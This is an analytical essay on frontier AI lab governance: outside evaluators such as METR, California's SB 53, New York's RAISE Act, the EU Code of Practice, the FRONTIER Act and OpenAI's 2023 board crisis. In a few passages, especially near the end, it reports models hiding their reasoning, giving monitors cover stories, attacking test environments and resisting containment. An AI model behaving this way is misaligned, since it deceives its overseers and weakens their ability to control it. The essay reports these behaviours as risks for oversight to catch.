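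OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessment, said the groups have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company also points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the programme is worthless, and even Mowshowitz considers the four groups credible and their investigations valuable. But this answer doesn't address the complaint about the pledge, because an employee would normally read internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking permission. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check is the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators, and the one most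 likely to reveal that a manager has bypassed a finding.

### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

Anthropic had outsiders review its risk assessments before any of them worked inside the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by two of its employees and another by METR, so readers could compare how insiders and outsiders judged the same argument.

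An outside evaluator can find weaknesses in a lab's evidence and reasoning, as METR did when it reviewed part of a later report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how people used the model. In its review of that section (2026), METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

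METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

The quality of the argument matters even when its conclusion is right, because the lab may use the same argument for the next model, which could be more dangerous. If a survey reveals little about a safe model, it will also reveal little about an unsafe one. An internal evaluator could have made the same criticism, but would have had less reason to insist on it once everyone agreed that the model was safe to use.

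Anthropic planned to revise the report after METR's comments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the expected changes and still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published both reviews and an explanation of how they differed. It had done the same in March with two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, according to METR's review of that report (2026). This lets readers see what an outsider objected to before the company could revise the text. METR's review didn't stop or delay a model, and it had no power to do so.

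In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. This finding was harder for Anthropic to treat as a problem of presentation. METR used staff interviews and internal data from about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. METR's work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

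Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The second reason is valid, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and only people who have read the full version can judge whether they went further than safety required.

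## Does any law require this separation?

None of the main laws on advanced AI in California, New York or the European Union requires a lab's risk team to report to the board, or stops a head of research from setting an evaluator's pay. Labs can mostly choose their own chain of command, as long as they publish their safety rules and follow them. California's law goes a little further on employees' complaints, and the EU's voluntary code goes a little further on audits.

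### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In late January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research group LawAI.

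A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, but the law doesn't specify what these should be. Larkfield could write that its risk leader reports to the head of research, and comply by keeping it that way. If it promised a direct line to the board and then cut that line, the state attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced this maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

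There is a case for letting companies choose their own reporting structure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that because AI changes so fast, early rules could lock in ineffective policies, but waiting could expose people to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices and gives public bodies ways to verify what the companies claim. The Dodd-Frank results from banking also suggest that imposing a structure on reluctant companies may achieve little.

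But holding companies to their promises gives them a reason to promise less, and they can choose which promises to put in the binding document. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as evidence that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. Breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore may not break the law. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic couldn't safely claim that a risk officer has powers the officer lacks.

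The law also does little to stop managers from redefining a threshold. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Larkfield could raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and publish the new framework and its justification on 30 June.

### Complaints that must reach the directors

Within SB 53, the rules on employee complaints come closest to requiring a direct line to the board. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has violated SB 53. Each month, the company must update the employee on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the complaints and its responses with its officers and directors.

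LawAI considers this quarterly sharing the channel's most important feature because it lets the board check whether the channel works. Anthropic's policy promises its directors something very similar, so part of that promise is already a legal requirement for any large developer.

If a complaint accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the law doesn't expressly forbid it from doing so. The law also doesn't specify who runs the channel. If Larkfield gave that job to the head of research, the directors would read about complaints only after the person most likely to be accused had investigated them.

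The timing is a bigger weakness. If the directors get an update on 31 December and an evaluator complains on 2 January that Larkfield has skipped a required test, they may not see the complaint until the end of March. By then, customers could have had the model for two months.

Only "covered employees" have a guaranteed right to use the channel for catastrophic risks. These are employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model evading its developer's control and injuring someone. Evaluators and risk team members should qualify. According to LawAI, the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few people on a safety team, and a court may have to decide.

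### Protection from retaliation

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers, including those with less revenue, from punishing a covered employee for reporting such a danger or breach to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't name directors, but they probably count as people with authority over the employee. It also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so SB 53 by itself offers little help to an employee whose company objects to what they told METR.

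If Larkfield's risk leader reported a danger to the attorney general in May and was dismissed in July, they would have to show in court that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Larkfield would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The court could order a temporary remedy while the case continued, but it would first have to consider the effect on other employees who might speak up.

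LawAI puts the official fine for retaliation at up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of the minimum revenue at which a company counts as large. An employee's lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat.

Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or breach is real. An evaluator with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this law if managers identified and retaliated against them.

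SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill before it passed. It also doesn't protect the organisations that evaluate models for labs. This is a serious gap, because labs often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. METR's staff at Anthropic depend on their contract and on METR's support for protection.

### California's rules for auditors

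An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to have an outside audit every year starting in 2030, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The delay would have given a young industry time to train enough auditors. The final law only requires companies to describe their approach to using outside assessors and, when they release a model, to disclose how much those assessors were involved.

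Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can check whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As CIO Dive describes them, these laws regulate auditors but don't require any lab to hire one. They could still help a board that wants an independent opinion, since directors could choose an auditor from the register without having to rely on management's recommendation.

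### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply, but those that don't sign it must show this another way.

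Under the eighth commitment in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, companies should assign responsibility for oversight of systemic risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. These four responsibilities correspond closely, in that order, to the board and the three lines described earlier.

According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs has to document who is responsible for assessing its risk management, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Larkfield couldn't keep this assessment inside its research division, but it could still choose whether to use its own auditors or an outside firm, and how to organise them. The reporting requirement covers the assessment of risk management as a whole, so a dispute about one model could reach the directors months later as an example of a weak procedure, or might not reach them at all.

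The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law closely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish and comply with their frameworks (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). Penalties can reach $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends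 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

The two states differ more in who enforces the law. New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department also supervises banks, where a risk officer's access to the board is a familiar issue, so it might take more interest in a lab's chain of command than the law requires.

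New York's general whistleblower law is also broader than California's. LawAI notes that it protects contractors and covers reports of a significant danger to even one person. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have more protection than one in San Francisco.

### Two federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other House members on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that US legislation on AI had largely stalled. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

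The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closer to addressing reporting lines than any of the state laws. It would require large developers to have an annual outside audit, and the auditor would have to assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for the safety framework. At Larkfield, an auditor could reasonably object that the head of research can dismiss the risk leader.

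Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so managers couldn't soften the findings before the government saw them. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

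The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, which seems broad enough to include a compute cap. An initial order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This would let someone outside the company override management, but only if a catastrophe were imminent.

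The FRONTIER Act has no section protecting whistleblowers, although an earlier draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, did. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that any employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but would have no new protection against being fired for it. The bill would also displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its sponsors' summary doesn't list whistleblower protection among the subjects states could no longer regulate, so California's rules on retaliation might survive.

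Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November is less detailed. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators at all frontier AI companies, with "roughly employee-like access", as quoted by Stanton, to safety practices and risk controls. The evaluators could work for the government or for private organisations that it licenses, and Amodei cites bank supervision as a model, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to the plan. Under such a law, labs could not turn these evaluators away, so they would lose much of their influence over evaluators who now depend on an invitation. But banks could not turn away resident examiners either, and some examiners still deferred to the banks.

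Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or release, under a defined procedure, if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Unlike the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, he thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further.

### How an outside channel changes the bargain

For a finding to reach Larkfield's board, everyone in the chain has to pass it on, but any one employee can take it outside. Suppose all 15 members of the risk team know that Larkfield skipped a required test, and each has a 5% chance of telling the attorney general, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

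1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54,

or about 54%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figure would probably be lower. But the head of research can no longer rely on a quiet understanding with the risk leader, because the other 14 would also have to stay silent.

The channel can change managers' behaviour even if nobody uses it. A head of research who expects a leak has reason to answer the finding properly, and the chief executive has reason to tell the directors before the attorney general does. The directors also have more reason to act, because complaints in a quarterly update create a record that shareholders could use against them under Delaware law.

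The strength of this threat depends on what happens after a report. The ten-day wait in the earlier example cost Larkfield up to $24 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If Larkfield could avoid the wait by breaking one rule in its framework, it would save money even if it were certain to pay the fine. Reports to the attorney general are also exempt from California's public records law, so they don't automatically become public.

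A public lawsuit could cost Larkfield much more. If it cost the company $200 million in contracts, waiting would be cheaper whenever the chance of such a lawsuit was above 12% ($24 million ÷ $200 million).

The channel could also make managers more secretive. If they worry that any awkward memo may reach the attorney general, they may share less with evaluators or discuss problems only in person. Anonymous complaints and monthly updates may reduce this risk, because employees can see whether the company is responding before they decide to report outside the company.

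### Findings the laws don't reach

How useful an outside channel is depends on whether the finding fits the legal definitions. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

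Here is how SB 53 would probably apply to five disputes at Larkfield, if it counted as a large developer.

| Dispute | Does SB 53 protect an evaluator who reports it? | Could the state act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers skip a test that the framework requires | Yes | Yes, the attorney general can sue |
| Managers follow the framework but release a model that gives real help with a biological weapon | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe in the danger | No clear power |
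| The model could help human hackers do $100 billion of damage | Probably not | No clear power |
| The chatbot responds dangerously to a suicidal user | Not as a catastrophic risk | Not under SB 53's catastrophic-risk rules |
| The head of research refuses a compute cap after an inconclusive test | Probably not | No |

LawAI points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however large. This is surprising, given how much labs worry about human hackers. The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap by including help with cyber weapons when that help isn't publicly available.

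The compute cap is the hardest case because refusing it breaks no law. The evaluators' test software was faulty, so they may lack reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger, even though they want the run stopped so they can check for one. Stronger evidence would protect them if they reported it, but wouldn't stop the run. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that the state emergency office, which receives reports of safety incidents, has no clear power to make companies change course.

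A lab can close some of this gap itself. If Larkfield wrote its escalation ladder into the framework it publishes under SB 53, the head of research could still refuse a cap, but the company would be legally required to send the refusal to the risk committee. An evaluator who saw the company fail to do so could report the breach without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

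## When does a direct line to the board fail?

Suppose Larkfield writes its escalation ladder into its published framework, so the risk leader's recommendation has to reach the directors on time. The directors may still be unable to enforce a decision or unwilling to make one. They may not understand the evidence, or the evidence may be wrong. Colleagues may also stop confiding in the risk leader. OpenAI's directors had trouble enforcing a decision in November 2023.

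### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

The crisis began with complaints that reached the directors without going through the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told fellow director Helen Toner he had serious concerns about Altman. At other directors' request, he wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing advanced AI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also complained. She later testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

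Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to the firing. Lopatto reports that Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

On Friday 17 November the directors voted 4–0 to fire Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job.

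Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest. The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she moved to rehire Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. By Monday the directors had replaced her. Late on Sunday Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return. On Monday 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, according to another Fortune report (2023). Many also had money at stake, because the firing endangered a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

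Five days after the firing, the board voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever voted for this too, and testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Of the directors who had fired Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and called the episode "amateur city", Courthouse News reports. Microsoft hardly needed to demand anything, because it held a licence to OpenAI's technology and could offer the staff jobs doing much the same work.

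OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, it concluded that the directors who fired him had acted within their powers, but that his conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that they had hurried, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond, and that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

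WilmerHale attributed the board's decision to fire Altman to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This seems to conflict with Sutskever's report, and with TechCrunch's account, in which the early launch of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags. All three could be partly right if the directors worried less about any one product than about whether they could believe Altman. According to ABC7 News, Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

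OpenAI's directors had the information and the legal power to act. But their decision could bind only people who stayed at the company, and almost all employees were ready to leave. A compute cap has the same weakness if the researchers it restricts can take their work to a company without one.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter that compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights.

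Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. But nobody knows what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Fried and Reiter also found only three companies that had ever had such guardians.

A board has a better chance of enforcing a smaller decision than of dismissing the chief executive. A ten-day cap leaves the chief executive in office and the employees' shares intact, so staff have far less reason to revolt. Directors should also give written reasons and hear the manager's answer. Telling the main investors in advance is harder advice to follow, because they may warn the chief executive, who can then organise resistance before the vote.

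Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, according to Fortune (2024).

### Boards that a founder controls

Shareholders elect a company's directors, so a founder with most of the votes can usually replace them. Founders who give their own shares extra votes can keep that control after selling most of the company. For example, a founder with 10% of the shares has about 53% of the votes if those shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one.

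Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls the company through shares with extra votes. Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and has voting control of it. An evaluator at either company who appeals to the directors is appealing to people the chief executive can replace. The directors know this, so he doesn't need to threaten them.

Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters through a single special share. That share carries no right to profits, so they could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep this control (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.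 A serious split among the founders over safety could therefore leave the choice of some directors to investors.

The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule that would require an independent committee to nominate directors. Reuters reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. A senior manager, who is also the chief executive's sister, therefore helps choose directors who may have to overrule management.

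A founder who controls the company can delay a model without fearing that shareholders will elect someone less careful. But safety then depends mostly on the founder's judgement. A direct line lets an evaluator inform the board, but it doesn't make the board independent of the founder.

The remedy is to give safety decisions to people the founder can't remove, which usually requires the founder's consent or outside pressure. OpenAI's settlement with two attorneys general placed its safety committee under a nonprofit. Fried doubts this goes far enough. Gioino reports that in June 2026 nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, which Altman had selected.

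### Directors and staff with money at stake

Directors who own shares may lose money by following a risk team's advice. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors. At the $83 offer price, each holding is worth about $20 billion, so a delay that cut the share price by 1% would cost each of them about $200 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and each would lose about $40 million on the shares they kept.

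Directors with large shareholdings wouldn't necessarily put money first, and people that rich may not much notice the loss. But directors without a stake are more credible judges. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, but they don't vote on releases. Larkfield could pay its three risk committee members in cash and have directors with large shareholdings abstain from votes on safety limits.

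Staff have the same incentive. Anthropic let some current and former employees sell around 300 million shares as soon as trading began, and roughly another 300 million become tradable on 15 December, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*. An employee who plans to sell that day has a reason to hope no bad safety news comes out before then. Labs could reduce this pressure on evaluators by paying them less in shares and more in cash.

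### Investors, rivals and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company was briefly worth $2 trillion, then lost about $109 billion in value the next day. The shares first fell below the offer price on 24 November, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026).

These falls don't show that investors punished Anthropic for being careful. AI shares were falling generally, and the Nasdaq index lost 5.3% on Anthropic's second day of trading. *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* attributes investors' mood to doubts about the industry's huge spending and to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic had also disclosed its pretraining delay before investors bought the shares.

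Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, which can push the price down. A lower share price makes it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of the shares it pays staff with. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the listing. Even with the proceeds of the offering, Anthropic would have to cover most of those commitments from revenue or further fundraising.

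A limit on internal research is also particularly awkward given the listing documents. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Larkfield's cap on AI agents would restrict that work. Customers add to the pressure, and Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the labs' September pledges to slow down had unsettled some of them.

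Even directors with no shares may reject a cap because they fear that a less careful lab would take the lead. They are sometimes right, but they could use the same fear to justify ignoring almost any finding. A board can ask what the competitor has released and how much of its lead the lab would lose in a short delay, but rules that bind all the labs would help more.

There is evidence that Anthropic will give up commercial advantages for safety. It warns investors in its documents that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, NDTV Profit reports. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei points out that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when its safeguards against cyberattacks were stronger. He thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months.

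But Anthropic was a private company then, and it also decided on the pretraining delay before its shares began trading. We don't know how its directors would treat a new warning that was costly to act on now that the company is listed. They might also have less support from staff than before. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies who helped to make it, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a cautious board needs its employees' support.

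### Boards that are too slow or don't understand

A board that meets four times a year has about 91 days between meetings, so a finding that arrives at a random time waits about 46 days on average. If Larkfield lets disputed runs continue, its 50,000 chips will complete about a third of the planned 6×10²⁶-operation training run in those 46 days.

| When directors can decide | Average wait | Share of the run completed meanwhile |
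|---|---|---|
| Four meetings a year | 46 days | 33% |
| Seven meetings a year | 26 days | 19% |
| Monthly meetings | 15 days | 11% |
| A director on call | 1 day at most | Less than 1% |

More frequent board meetings help, but even monthly ones would be too slow when a model is already attacking its test environment. Boards also tend to treat release as the decision point, although employees may have been using the model for months by then. If Anthropic's directors had waited until just before general release to consider the Mythos models, they would have been about four months late.

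During those months, a model can help to build its successor. Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies to promote AI safety, points out that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. He also complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding rules on internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

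A board can act quickly enough by delegating the power to suspend. Larkfield's board could widen the risk leader's right to suspend a release for ten days to cover training runs and internal use, and put one director on call to extend or lift a suspension. The authorisation should specify what the risk leader can stop and require a report to all the directors within a day. An on-call director who knows little about AI might give in to a confident chief executive on the phone, so the committee should also hire and pay its own technical adviser.

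Directors can also make some decisions in advance. For example, they might order internal use of a model to stop if it completes more than 12 of 20 steps in a simulated break-in, and to resume only after the committee has met. The risk team could then act within minutes, and the directors would have had time to think. Such rules work only for dangers that somebody anticipated.

Speed doesn't help if directors can't judge the dispute. In October 2026, the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee were the head of a drug company and a former White House official. The drug company head should know a good deal about testing dangerous products before sale, and could probably tell whether Anthropic had followed a sound procedure. But either member would probably struggle to decide alone whether a software fault explained a surprising test result. A committee of two can also split evenly,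 so it needs a rule for ties.

### Weak findings and false alarms

Sometimes the directors hear the finding in time, understand it and reasonably side with management. Suppose 1 in 20 of Larkfield's models is dangerous, and its test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged models, or 17%, would be dangerous, so a director who always backed management against the test would be right about five times in six.

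The test shouldn't be ignored, because a 17% chance of serious danger can justify a ten-day wait even if it can't justify cancelling the model. A risk team with uncertain evidence should therefore ask for a short, reversible measure, such as a delay to repeat the test, and explain what result would make it withdraw the recommendation.

False alarms still damage the team's standing. Suppose the directors think their risk team is equally likely to be careful, flagging 20% of harmless models, or alarmist, flagging 60%. The team then flags three models that turn out to be harmless. Each false alarm is three times as likely from an alarmist team, so if the directors consider only these alarms, the odds that the team is alarmist rise to 27 to 1.

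But suppose the team had also correctly cleared seven other harmless models. An alarmist team is only half as likely as a careful one to clear each of these. Over all ten models, the odds are

3³ × 0.5⁷ = 0.21,

which is nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the team being careful. Directors who remember only the alarms can therefore lose faith in a perfectly good team. Larkfield should keep a record of every judgement the team makes, including the models it clears.

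Even with a full record, it's hard to tell which warnings were false alarms. A correct warning may look unnecessary if the company fixes the problem before release, because nothing bad happens. If managers release the model despite a correct warning, they will probably still seem right. In the earlier cyberattack example, a real danger led to an attack only 1 time in 200, so managers who ignored it would see no attack the other 199 times.

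Anthropic has a similar problem with the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. Filters strict enough to block almost everything dangerous also block many harmless questions. Amodei says biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Anthropic intends to keep the filters because it thinks the threat is serious enough. A board could likewise decide how many false alarms it will accept, and tell the risk team before the first one occurs.

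Without that assurance, a direct line can make the team too cautious about speaking up. The internal auditors in the reporting-line experiment rated fraud risk lower when they expected to report to the board's audit committee. A team that has already embarrassed itself in front of the directors has even more reason to wait until it is certain.

Some evidence may also become weaker as models improve. Evaluators can sometimes find a plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning. If the model hides that reasoning or writes a misleading version, evaluators have less to show the board, and managers can truthfully say the concern is unproven.

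### When colleagues stop talking

Evaluators learn a lot from casual conversations. A researcher might mention that a training method has started to produce odd behaviour, or that somebody turned off a monitor because it was slowing things down. If researchers think the board will discuss such remarks at its next meeting, they may keep them to themselves.

Suppose Larkfield's researchers mention 100 possible problems a year to the risk team, and the two groups fix 60 of them together without writing a memo. If the new line to the board makes researchers mention only half as many, about 30 problems a year may go unfixed. The board won't hear about those problems, because the risk team never learned of them. The directors might take the smaller number of reports as a sign of improvement.

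People who use the line may also face personal consequences. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in Altman's firing, lost his seat on the board and left OpenAI in May 2024. Murati also left. Gioino notes that neither set up a body of mission guardians like OpenAI's when they started their own companies. They may have had other reasons for leaving, but their example is unlikely to encourage an evaluator who is deciding whether to go to the board.

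Routine meetings between the risk leader and the directors would make the direct line less alarming to colleagues. Larkfield should also decide what the risk leader must report. A researcher's tentative worry could stay within the two teams if they resolve it within a week, but the risk leader would always tell the committee about a disabled monitor or a skipped test. Reports can usually describe what went wrong without naming the person who mentioned it.

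It also helps if employees outside the risk team can raise concerns above their managers. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for all employees and contractors. When there are several ways to report a concern, colleagues have less reason to treat the risk team as informers. But anonymous complaints are harder to follow up, so a hotline can't replace researchers who trust the evaluators enough to talk to them.

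### What would a board line have changed in November 2026?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. Employees who understood the consequences of releasing such models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

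OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited its pretraining delay. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A direct line could have helped if the employees were right about their executives. Evaluators could have shown the directors test results and made management respond to the results, while a newspaper reader has only anonymous descriptions. The directors could then have suspended internal use of a model until the company had better safeguards. Mills doesn't report whether the directors had already heard these warnings, so the leak doesn't prove that there was no direct line. Some employees may have gone to a journalist because they wanted the public to know as well.

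A direct line to the board would not have settled what to do. Some insiders thought the companies could solve the control problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models altogether. People also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. The directors would have had to choose between these views without a proven method of controlling the most advanced models, so they could have stopped a model but not made it safe to use. They would also have faced the same competitors and, at Anthropic, a share price that fell below the offer price that same day.

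Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees "sounding the alarm", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. At a congressional hearing, those employees would be speaking to people no founder can vote out, but most lawmakers would probably find the test results even harder to judge than the directors would.
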